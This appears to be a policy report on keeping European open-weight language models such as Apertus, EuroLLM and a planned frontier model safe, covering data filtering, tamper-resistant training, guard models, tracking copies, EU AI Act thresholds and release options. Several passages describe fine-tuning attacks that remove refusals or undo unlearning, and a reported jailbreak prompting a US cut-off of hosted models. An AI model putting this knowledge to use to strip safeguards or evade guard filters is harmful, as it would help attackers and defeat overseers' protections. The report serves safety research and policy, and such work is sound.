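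Filtering out toxic text also seems much less durable. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which were trained on data filtered for harmful language, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suspect this is because filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour. A laboratory technique consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. Being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special facts, and a model can learn to do either from ordinary text or a few examples.

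*Deep Ignorance* came out in August 2025, only a month before the first Apertus, so the team could hardly have used it for that model. Filtering was harder for version 1.5 because the team continued training the old models, and filtering the new text would not have removed what those models had already learned.

The weapons tests by EPFL and its partners cannot show whether Apertus lacks the knowledge of advanced biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. Their test of version 1.5 covered an attacker making a weapon at home and excluded biological and nuclear weapons because these need specialised equipment or materials. They consider such tests important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. With its refusals removed, Apertus gave realistic-looking recipes, but none was sufficient for making a weapon at home, and none added to what is on the web. This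 result supports the decision to release Apertus.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can still try to make a model harder to alter after training it. In circuit breaking, for example, they adjust the model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity and prevents a useful answer. This is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data, and it addresses a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, models with circuit breaking failed to answer sensitive biology questions even when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

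However, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the protection, even though nobody was trying to attack the model. Combining circuit breaking with filtering made models more resistant to several attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing text.

Other methods have similar problems. Developers often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them, according to the survey. Those that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods.

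O'Brien and colleagues also tried training a model on biology documents that another model had rewritten to contain errors. This training did not help much, and often increased the model's score on the hazardous questions. They suspect that even false biology made the model more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

No developer of the ten most popular open-weight language model families in the survey reported using tamper-resistant training. A public builder could add it at modest cost to stop casual misuse, but should not count on it when deciding whether a model is safe to publish.

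### Filters that hosts add

A host can run a second model that checks each request and answer and blocks the harmful ones. Alibaba and IBM publish such guard models, so a small nonprofit host would not have to build its own. The host pays for extra computing on every request, and the guard model will block some honest users' questions. It is also likely to work poorly in small languages, as the Swiss team found when a moderation tool missed a threat in Portuguese.

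Anyone who runs the weights privately can leave out the safety filter. Tse and colleagues still recommend publishing such filters, known as guard models, with the weights, because the filters prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other developers something to build on. A school or hospital that installs Apertus has no reason to disable a filter that protects its own users.

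Hosting could also reduce how much data filtering hinders scientific research. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider of a closed model could leave hazardous knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database for trusted users. A public builder could adapt this by publishing filtered weights for everyone and giving approved virologists a hosted version connected to the database. Attackers with the weights would have to collect the documents themselves. The builder would have to secure the database and decide who qualifies, which public health agencies are used to doing but computing centres may not be.

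### Tracking modified copies

Tracking can show where a model has gone, but it does not prevent misuse. If someone publishes a derivative of EuroLLM that no longer refuses harmful requests, EuroLLM's builder can ask the hosting website to remove it, provided that someone recognises the model.

Developers can plant a watermark in the weights before release, such as a faint pattern in the numbers or an unusual response to a secret prompt. Common changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models, and storing the weights less precisely to save space can erase many watermarks. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models, without any preparation before release, to estimate whether one descends from the other. A single comparison takes little compute, so a developer could check suspicious uploads against its own model. Mapping every model on Hugging Face this way would take millions of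 comparisons, according to the survey, with perhaps thousands of new uploads each day.

Current comparison methods do not handle models merged from several parents well, and they can miss a model trained on the original's answers. People can also deliberately disguise a model's origin. Tracking is therefore better at measuring how a model spreads among honest and careless users than at finding a determined attacker, who may never upload a copy.

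Tse and colleagues see websites that distribute models as the main remaining place for controls, because these sites can check who uploads and downloads models. But according to the survey, the sites already struggle to find models that break their rules.

### Checking a filter without revealing what it removed

Developers of fully open models promise to publish their training data and the code that prepared it, so that outsiders can check their claims. If that code includes a filter for weapons knowledge, anyone can use it to find hazardous text by running it on the same web pages and keeping what it rejects. Other developers can avoid this problem by not publishing their filters.

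The rejected pages were already public, which limits the harm. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist also flagged many harmless documents, so most of the collection would be ordinary biology. But if an attacker's main difficulty is finding good text to retrain a filtered model, a ready-sorted collection would solve that problem. A more precise filter would make the collection more useful to the attacker, because less of it would be harmless. With token filtering, published training text would have visible gaps, which anyone who found the original page could fill in.

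Commercial developers mostly avoid the problem by disclosing little about their filtering. The developers of six of the ten model families in the survey mention curating data for safety, some in only a few sentences. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading companies that had mentioned such filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how they measured success. Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies, which fully open projects are meant to make unnecessary.

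O'Brien and colleagues published their models, code and training data but withheld the documents that the filter had removed. This offers little protection, because the collection they filtered is public, and someone with enough computing power could probably repeat the filtering to recover those documents.

A stricter builder could also withhold the blocklist and classifier while publishing all the text it used for training. Outsiders could then search that text for hazardous documents the filter had missed, which is the more important error for safety, but they could not see how much harmless science it had removed by mistake. This compromise is harder for a project like Apertus, which publishes scripts for rebuilding its data, because the scripts would have to include the filter. Apertus could instead publish a list of the documents it kept, but comparing that list with the original web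 collection would still reveal which documents the filter removed.

Vetted reviewers could examine the removed material and the filter under a confidentiality agreement, then publish error rates for each subject and language. The WMDP documents that O'Brien and colleagues used are a precedent, since researchers must apply to receive them. The Swiss team also has some of the arrangements in place. It gives outside evaluators early access to its models and provides its safety review on request. The drawback is that the builder chooses the reviewers, unless a regulator or another independent body does.

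Anyone with the weights can also measure what the finished model knows, and how much further training it takes to restore the filtered knowledge, without seeing the removed documents. The builder could make these tests more informative by publishing two small models, one trained with the filter and one without. Small models are the practical choice because few public projects could afford to train a large one twice. In principle, the builder could also use cryptography to prove that a training run excluded certain data without revealing the data, but according to the survey, this would take too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

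No public builder is known to have adopted any of these compromises for a general-purpose language model. *Deep Ignorance* comes closest because a government institute took part, but its models were made for research. OpenEuroLLM describes Prelude as not safety-filtered, so the project has no filter to disclose or keep secret. A filter would not necessarily break the project's promises to its funder. The EU's call asked for the training datasets, and a builder can publish those in full while withholding the text it filtered out.

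## Rules and release options for a public model near the frontier

Public developers of AI models in Europe have so far decided for themselves whether to filter hazardous text out of training data or test their models for weapons knowledge. EU law leaves them that choice while their models are small, but requires much more once the computing used in training passes a set threshold. One European project that aims to build a frontier model has promised to publish the weights, though no one yet knows what the model will be able to do.

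### The two computing marks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers any organisation that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, so it can reach Swiss universities as well as French companies. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, the Commission's guidelines add to this loose definition a figure for training of more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

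Developers of these models normally have to document how they built them, for regulators and for companies that want to build on them. They must also have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty but not from the other two, which is why the Swiss team published the data summary that the AI Accountability Lab graded.

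The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety, security or society as a whole. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it.

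The usual rule of thumb, operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, shows roughly where public models stand.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* research model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| OpenEuroLLM's Prelude | 9.09 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 1.5, smaller version | 8 billion | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 |
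| Apertus (2025), larger version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 1.5, larger version | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 |

Apertus and Prelude fall between the lower and upper thresholds, so they keep the open-source exemption. The Swiss team's own estimate for the first large Apertus was 7 per cent higher than the figure the rule gives. Raising the figure for version 1.5 by the same percentage would bring it to about 7.6 × 10^24, still safely below the upper threshold.

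The larger Apertus may not stay below the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act counts all the computing that goes into training a model, so each further round of training adds to the total. The model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb, or 22 trillion with the correction. The Swiss team promises new weights at least twice a year. If every update added 2 trillion tokens, as version 1.5 did, the third or fourth would reach the threshold, probably in 2028. Smaller updates would delay this, and a larger Apertus 2 could bring it forward.

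Apertus would then face rules meant for the strongest models, even if it still trailed far behind them. The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B with roughly a ninth of the computing used for the first large Apertus model, yet Llama did better on most of the EuroLLM team's tests.

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, more than ten times the compute used to train Apertus. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also exempted academic research by accredited universities.

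### Duties above the upper mark

A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that independent experts wrote and the Commission endorsed in August 2025. A developer that does not sign has to explain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for these models, how it complies by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists LINAGORA, which helped build France's Luciole, and Domyn among the signatories, but not ETH Zurich or EPFL. The Code's safety chapter would matter to the two universities only if Apertus passed the 10^25 threshold.

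artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through that chapter step by step. The developer writes a safety framework and finishes it at least two weeks before release. The framework defines tiers of risk in measurable terms, including at least one that the developer's models have not yet reached. The developer then works out how the model could cause severe harm, tests it, estimates how likely and how bad the harm would be, and compares the result with the tiers. It has to leave a safety margin, because testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do and users may get round the safeguards. It sends the AI Office a report before release, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

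OpenEuroLLM's published plans contain nothing comparable. The Swiss team's own review can block a release, but the team keeps the criteria secret. Under the Code, it would have to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework.

The Code does not forbid developers from publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model, but several of its remedies stop working once the weights are public. The developer can no longer open access in phases, restrict uses or take the model off the market. The Commission has had the power to recall models since August 2026. A recall could end official distribution of an open model but would leave every existing copy in place. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Code recognises the problem of monitoring open models after release. The Code steers developers of these models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build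 on them.

Open release makes one of the Code's duties easier to meet. Developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this.

Developers also have to protect the weights from theft until they publish them. A developer above the threshold could therefore hardly follow OpenEuroLLM, which published checkpoints of Prelude while the model was still being trained. Publishing a late checkpoint of a large model would release most of the finished model's capabilities, possibly before anyone had completed the risk assessment.

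The AI Office can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an organisation with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is 40 per cent of OpenEuroLLM's total budget. That is enough to make a public developer take its paperwork seriously, but a fine imposed after the weights are released can't keep them from an attacker.

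### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European project most likely to meet these rules grew out of a competition. On 13 February 2026 the Commission invited proposals for a model with "at least 400 billion parameters" that would outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The winner receives up to 2.5 per cent of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing programme, for one year, but no cash. EuroHPC JU, which runs the programme, had bought 12 supercomputers by then, including JUPITER in Germany (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

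A private company had to lead each bid, and the companies had to be under EU control. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, adds that applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters. The model will therefore be public in that public machines train it and everyone may use it, but a company will build it.

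Cineca lists full alignment with "Open Science principles (including open weights and architecture)" as a condition. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* mentions a commitment to broad community access. The stated safety condition is compliance with the AI Act. None of these announcements specifies a licence, a test for misuse or a result that would justify keeping the weights private, though the guide for applicants or the winner's agreement with the Commission may.

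The Commission set looser terms in its earlier Large AI Grand Challenge, also part of the AI-BOOST project. Winners had to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, they could then either release the model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish only their research findings. The same choice in the 2026 contest would have let the winner withhold a dangerous model without breaking its promise.

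The European Commission picked EUROPA, which Domyn leads with Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. Marchandon reported in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, promised a fully open-source and reproducible model within a year. It would be trained from scratch, and companies and governments could run it on their own machines for free. "Reproducible" suggests that Domyn also plans to publish the training data and code, so the training method would spread along with the weights.

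Domyn has since raised $1.1 billion, nine-tenths of it debt, according to CzechCrunch's *Bude mít Evropa svůj ChatGPT?*. The money is for Colosseum, a supercomputer with about 6,000 chips that Domyn is building in southern Italy with Nvidia and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that also backs Domyn. The project is supposed to make Europe independent but relies on American chips and Gulf money. Even so, neither Nvidia nor G42 could take the weights away once Domyn had published them.

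A separate contest from Germany's innovation agency offers €125 million over two years to teams with radically new approaches (SPRIND, 2026). The agency aims to create three frontier laboratories in Europe, and the contest excludes incremental improvements to existing designs.

### Whether EUROPA's model would cross the mark

The contest's size requirement alone does not determine the model's legal status, because the Commission expects a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. For such a design, the rule of thumb uses only the number of parameters active at one time. If all 400 billion were active, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. If only 40 billion were active, it would take 3.6 × 10^24, about half of what the larger Apertus 1.5 used. K2 Horizon, which is almost as large as the planned model,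 has 23 billion active parameters.

Domyn could cross the mark of 10^25 operations. Assuming a round figure of 10^15 useful operations a second for each of Colosseum's 6,000 chips, the machine would pass it in about 19 days. But it is not clear that Domyn will train the EUROPA model there, and the model's numbers of active parameters and tokens are not public.

A model designed to match the best in the world could therefore keep an exemption meant for low-risk open projects. The Commission could still class it as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities. That would be awkward, because the Commission chose the consortium and arranged the computing, and its own AI Office would have to judge whether the model was safe to release. An assessment by an outside body, such as a national AI security institute, would be more credible.

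### Five ways to release a frontier model

The choice between open and closed has more than two answers. The table compares five that a public builder could adopt.

| Release policy | What it prevents | What the public gives up | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | Only what filtering or changing the model beforehand can prevent | Nothing | The funder, when it writes the terms |
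| Publish once comparable open models exist | An early gain for attackers | Early independent use of the model | The builder, but rivals set the pace |
| Tie openness to test results | Open release of models that fail | Certainty that the weights will come out | Whoever sets the thresholds |
| Give weights to vetted recipients | Most unauthorised use, until someone leaks a copy | Use without permission, public derivatives | An access committee |
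| Offer hosted access only | Removal of safeguards, unless someone steals the weights | Private use, free adaptation, independence from the host | The host and its government |

Immediate release serves every purpose that public AI projects have, and it may turn out to be the right policy for EUROPA. K2 Horizon trails the best downloadable model by 28 points on a general index. If EUROPA's model trailed by a similar margin and had no special strength in a dangerous field, restrictions would burden hospitals and small firms without protecting anyone. But Domyn promised to release the weights before anyone could know whether the model would be that far behind or at the frontier.

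### Waiting for comparable open models

A builder can remove most of the added risk by waiting until attackers can download an equally capable model from someone else. As with any estimate of marginal risk, the builder has to compare the models separately for each danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public model scores 70 in biology and 80 in hacking, that the best downloadable model scores 60 in both, and that open models gain two points a month in each. Open models would catch up in biology after five months and in hacking after ten, so the builder should wait ten months to release the weights. If it used the average of the two scores, it would release them after seven and a half months, when its model would still be five points better at hacking than anything attackers could already download. If the builder could lower the hacking score to 70 before release, as Tencent tried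 to do with its own model, it would need to wait only five months.

During the wait, the builder could offer the model as a hosted service, which software companies could use to find and repair flaws. This would need a separate budget, because the Commission's award is for training. Sharka argues that training a frontier model takes far less computing than serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

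By the time the weights were released, they would be no better than those anyone could already download. That is the purpose of the delay, but it removes much of the reason for building a frontier model. Cyron and Jitsev point out in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models* that nobody has shown that people can adapt an older generation of models to match the next one. Users of the delayed weights would stay behind the frontier, but they would still get a model that covers all 24 EU languages and whose training outsiders can inspect.

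The policy also depends on other developers. If companies stopped publishing the weights of strong models, a public builder that waited for them would never release its own. A fixed deadline would solve this, but it would require release on a date set years earlier, even if the model was dangerous. Reviewing the decision every few months, with a fresh comparison each time, seems better than either.

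### Tying openness to test results

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants openness to grow with the evidence that a model is safe. It published *Beyond the Binary* and *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, so the two documents represent one organisation's view. Under its proposal, models below set levels of risk would face minimal restrictions, while more capable models would need progressively stronger evidence that their developers could control the risk. The risk level would depend on the field and setting as well as the model's general ability.

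The Centre points to the UK AI Security Institute's safety cases as a form for that evidence. A safety case combines a precise claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For a public model, the claim might be that novices using the model with its refusals removed get no further in the laboratory than novices using the best existing open model. The evidence would be a trial with volunteers and an attempt to retrain the model on specialist texts. In the argument, the developer would have to explain why the volunteers resemble real attackers. A critic can challenge each part separately, which is harder when a developer states only that it found no reason for delay.

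The Centre wants national AI safety and security institutes to lead the work on thresholds and to involve specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Its example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisory board regularly examines how new technology affects the treaty. This would take part of the decision away from the developer. *Beyond the Binary* criticizes the current situation, in which one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A common standard would fix this among developers who accept it, but it would not bind a company in a country that ignores it.

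The main weakness is that the thresholds do not exist yet. Nobody has agreed how much help with virology is too much, and a grant would need a more specific condition than "release if the risk is acceptable". A vague standard might also let officials withhold a model for political reasons. Publishing the thresholds before training starts would reduce that danger.

Another of the Centre's proposals works against this one by suggesting that AI Factories, the EU's public computing centres for AI, could give preference to applicants who plan an open-source release. Applicants will then promise openness long before any test. The two proposals are compatible only if the promise is conditional, for example an open release unless an independent assessment finds that it would cross a stated threshold. The Centre comes closer to this in its advice on public procurement, where it would favour products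 with demonstrated safety evaluations over equally capable ones without published assessments.

### Vetted recipients and shared laboratories

The Centre proposes letting only verified researchers download models that exceed the thresholds but are valuable for research. It compares this with dbGaP and UK Biobank, American and British collections of genetic and health data that researchers must apply to use.

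The comparison with health datasets is only partly apt. A leaked dataset exposes the people in it, but leaked weights give an attacker the whole model, so the weights would have to go to only a small number of well-chosen laboratories, perhaps a few dozen.

The Centre also mentions sandboxed access, in which researchers experiment with a model inside a controlled environment without receiving the weights. This suits auditors, who mainly need to examine the model. It is of little use to a hospital that wants to run the model on its own patients' records, or to a small firm that wants to publish an adapted version.

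The Centre has separately promoted a "CERN for AI", a joint European laboratory named after the particle physics centre near Geneva. Such a laboratory would let member states share control of a model without publishing anything. Each state could hold a copy of the weights on its own secure machines, so no single government could cut off the rest. Each extra copy would be another target for thieves, but twenty or thirty guarded copies are far easier to protect than thousands. Countries outside the arrangement would still depend on those inside it.

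### What happened when the United States cut off a hosted model

A government order in June 2026 showed how quickly hosted access can end. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the US government had told it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company responded by switching both models off for every customer. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 for hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

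The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and customers began regaining access to the models on 1 July, 19 days after the announcement (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

Both sides of the dispute over open weights can cite this case. Anthropic switched off a hosted model worldwide because of a suspected flaw. If it had published the weights, no order could have shut the model down everywhere, and anyone who knew the jailbreak could have kept using that jailbreak. But customers in Europe who had done nothing wrong also lost a tool they depended on, and they had no say in the decision.

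Italy and Czechia have already treated foreign hosting and foreign weights differently. Marchandon reports that both countries restricted remote use of DeepSeek's models but allowed people to run them locally.

A public European host would protect European users from the US government but not from their own governments, which could close accounts or narrow the permitted uses after an election. A ministry in Kenya or Peru would depend on a foreign service whether the host was in Brussels or California.

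### Whether Europe should build such a model at all

The cut-off also divided European researchers. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must develop and run its own capable models because American ones can be switched off at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", a joint investment in models, chips and efficient computing on the scale of the European aircraft maker.

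Cyron and Jitsev, who work at two German public research centres, also argue that whoever builds the leading models decides what the next generation looks like and can withhold it for as long as they wish, while everyone else can use only what is released. They reject relying on other people's open weights, though this would be easier, because a publisher decides at each release whether to share the weights, and its government can intervene. Little can be learned from the finished weights about why a model behaves as it does, so a state that plans to use AI in its administration needs people who have built such a model and know its training data.

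Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute disagrees. He doubts that Europe can build models that compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and would rather secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the order came from the US government. Röttger's plan therefore depends on the trade threats, which would have to worry the US government more than a suspected security flaw did.

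Practical obstacles support his doubts. The Centre for Future Generations says the EU has 5 to 6 per cent of the world's AI computing, compared with roughly 75 per cent for the United States. It also counts fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy in advanced AI engineering. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks that even one European provider would be too few, because nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing their weights.

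As with smaller public models, most of these arguments are reasons to own a model, not to publish its weights. Cyron and Jitsev want open models, but a model that European states kept to themselves would address their concerns about access and expertise equally well.

Keeping the model private would do much less to limit the concentration of power. A public body that is the only holder of a frontier model and decides who may use it and for what has a good deal of the power that worries critics of large companies. Courts and elections constrain a public body in ways they do not constrain a private firm, but both work slowly, and foreigners cannot vote in the elections. Advocates of open weights can fairly say that publishing the weights is the only one of the five policies that leaves no gatekeeper.

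The Centre for Future Generations accepts the case against dependence and warns that adopting Chinese open models without scrutiny would replace one dependence with another. It wants public bodies to buy more from European developers of open-weight models, except where closed models are materially better. But it warns advocates of open models that one serious misuse incident could lead to restrictions on open models in general, much as nuclear accidents changed regulation and public opinion for decades. A publicly funded model would be especially vulnerable to that reaction, because voters would have paid for it.
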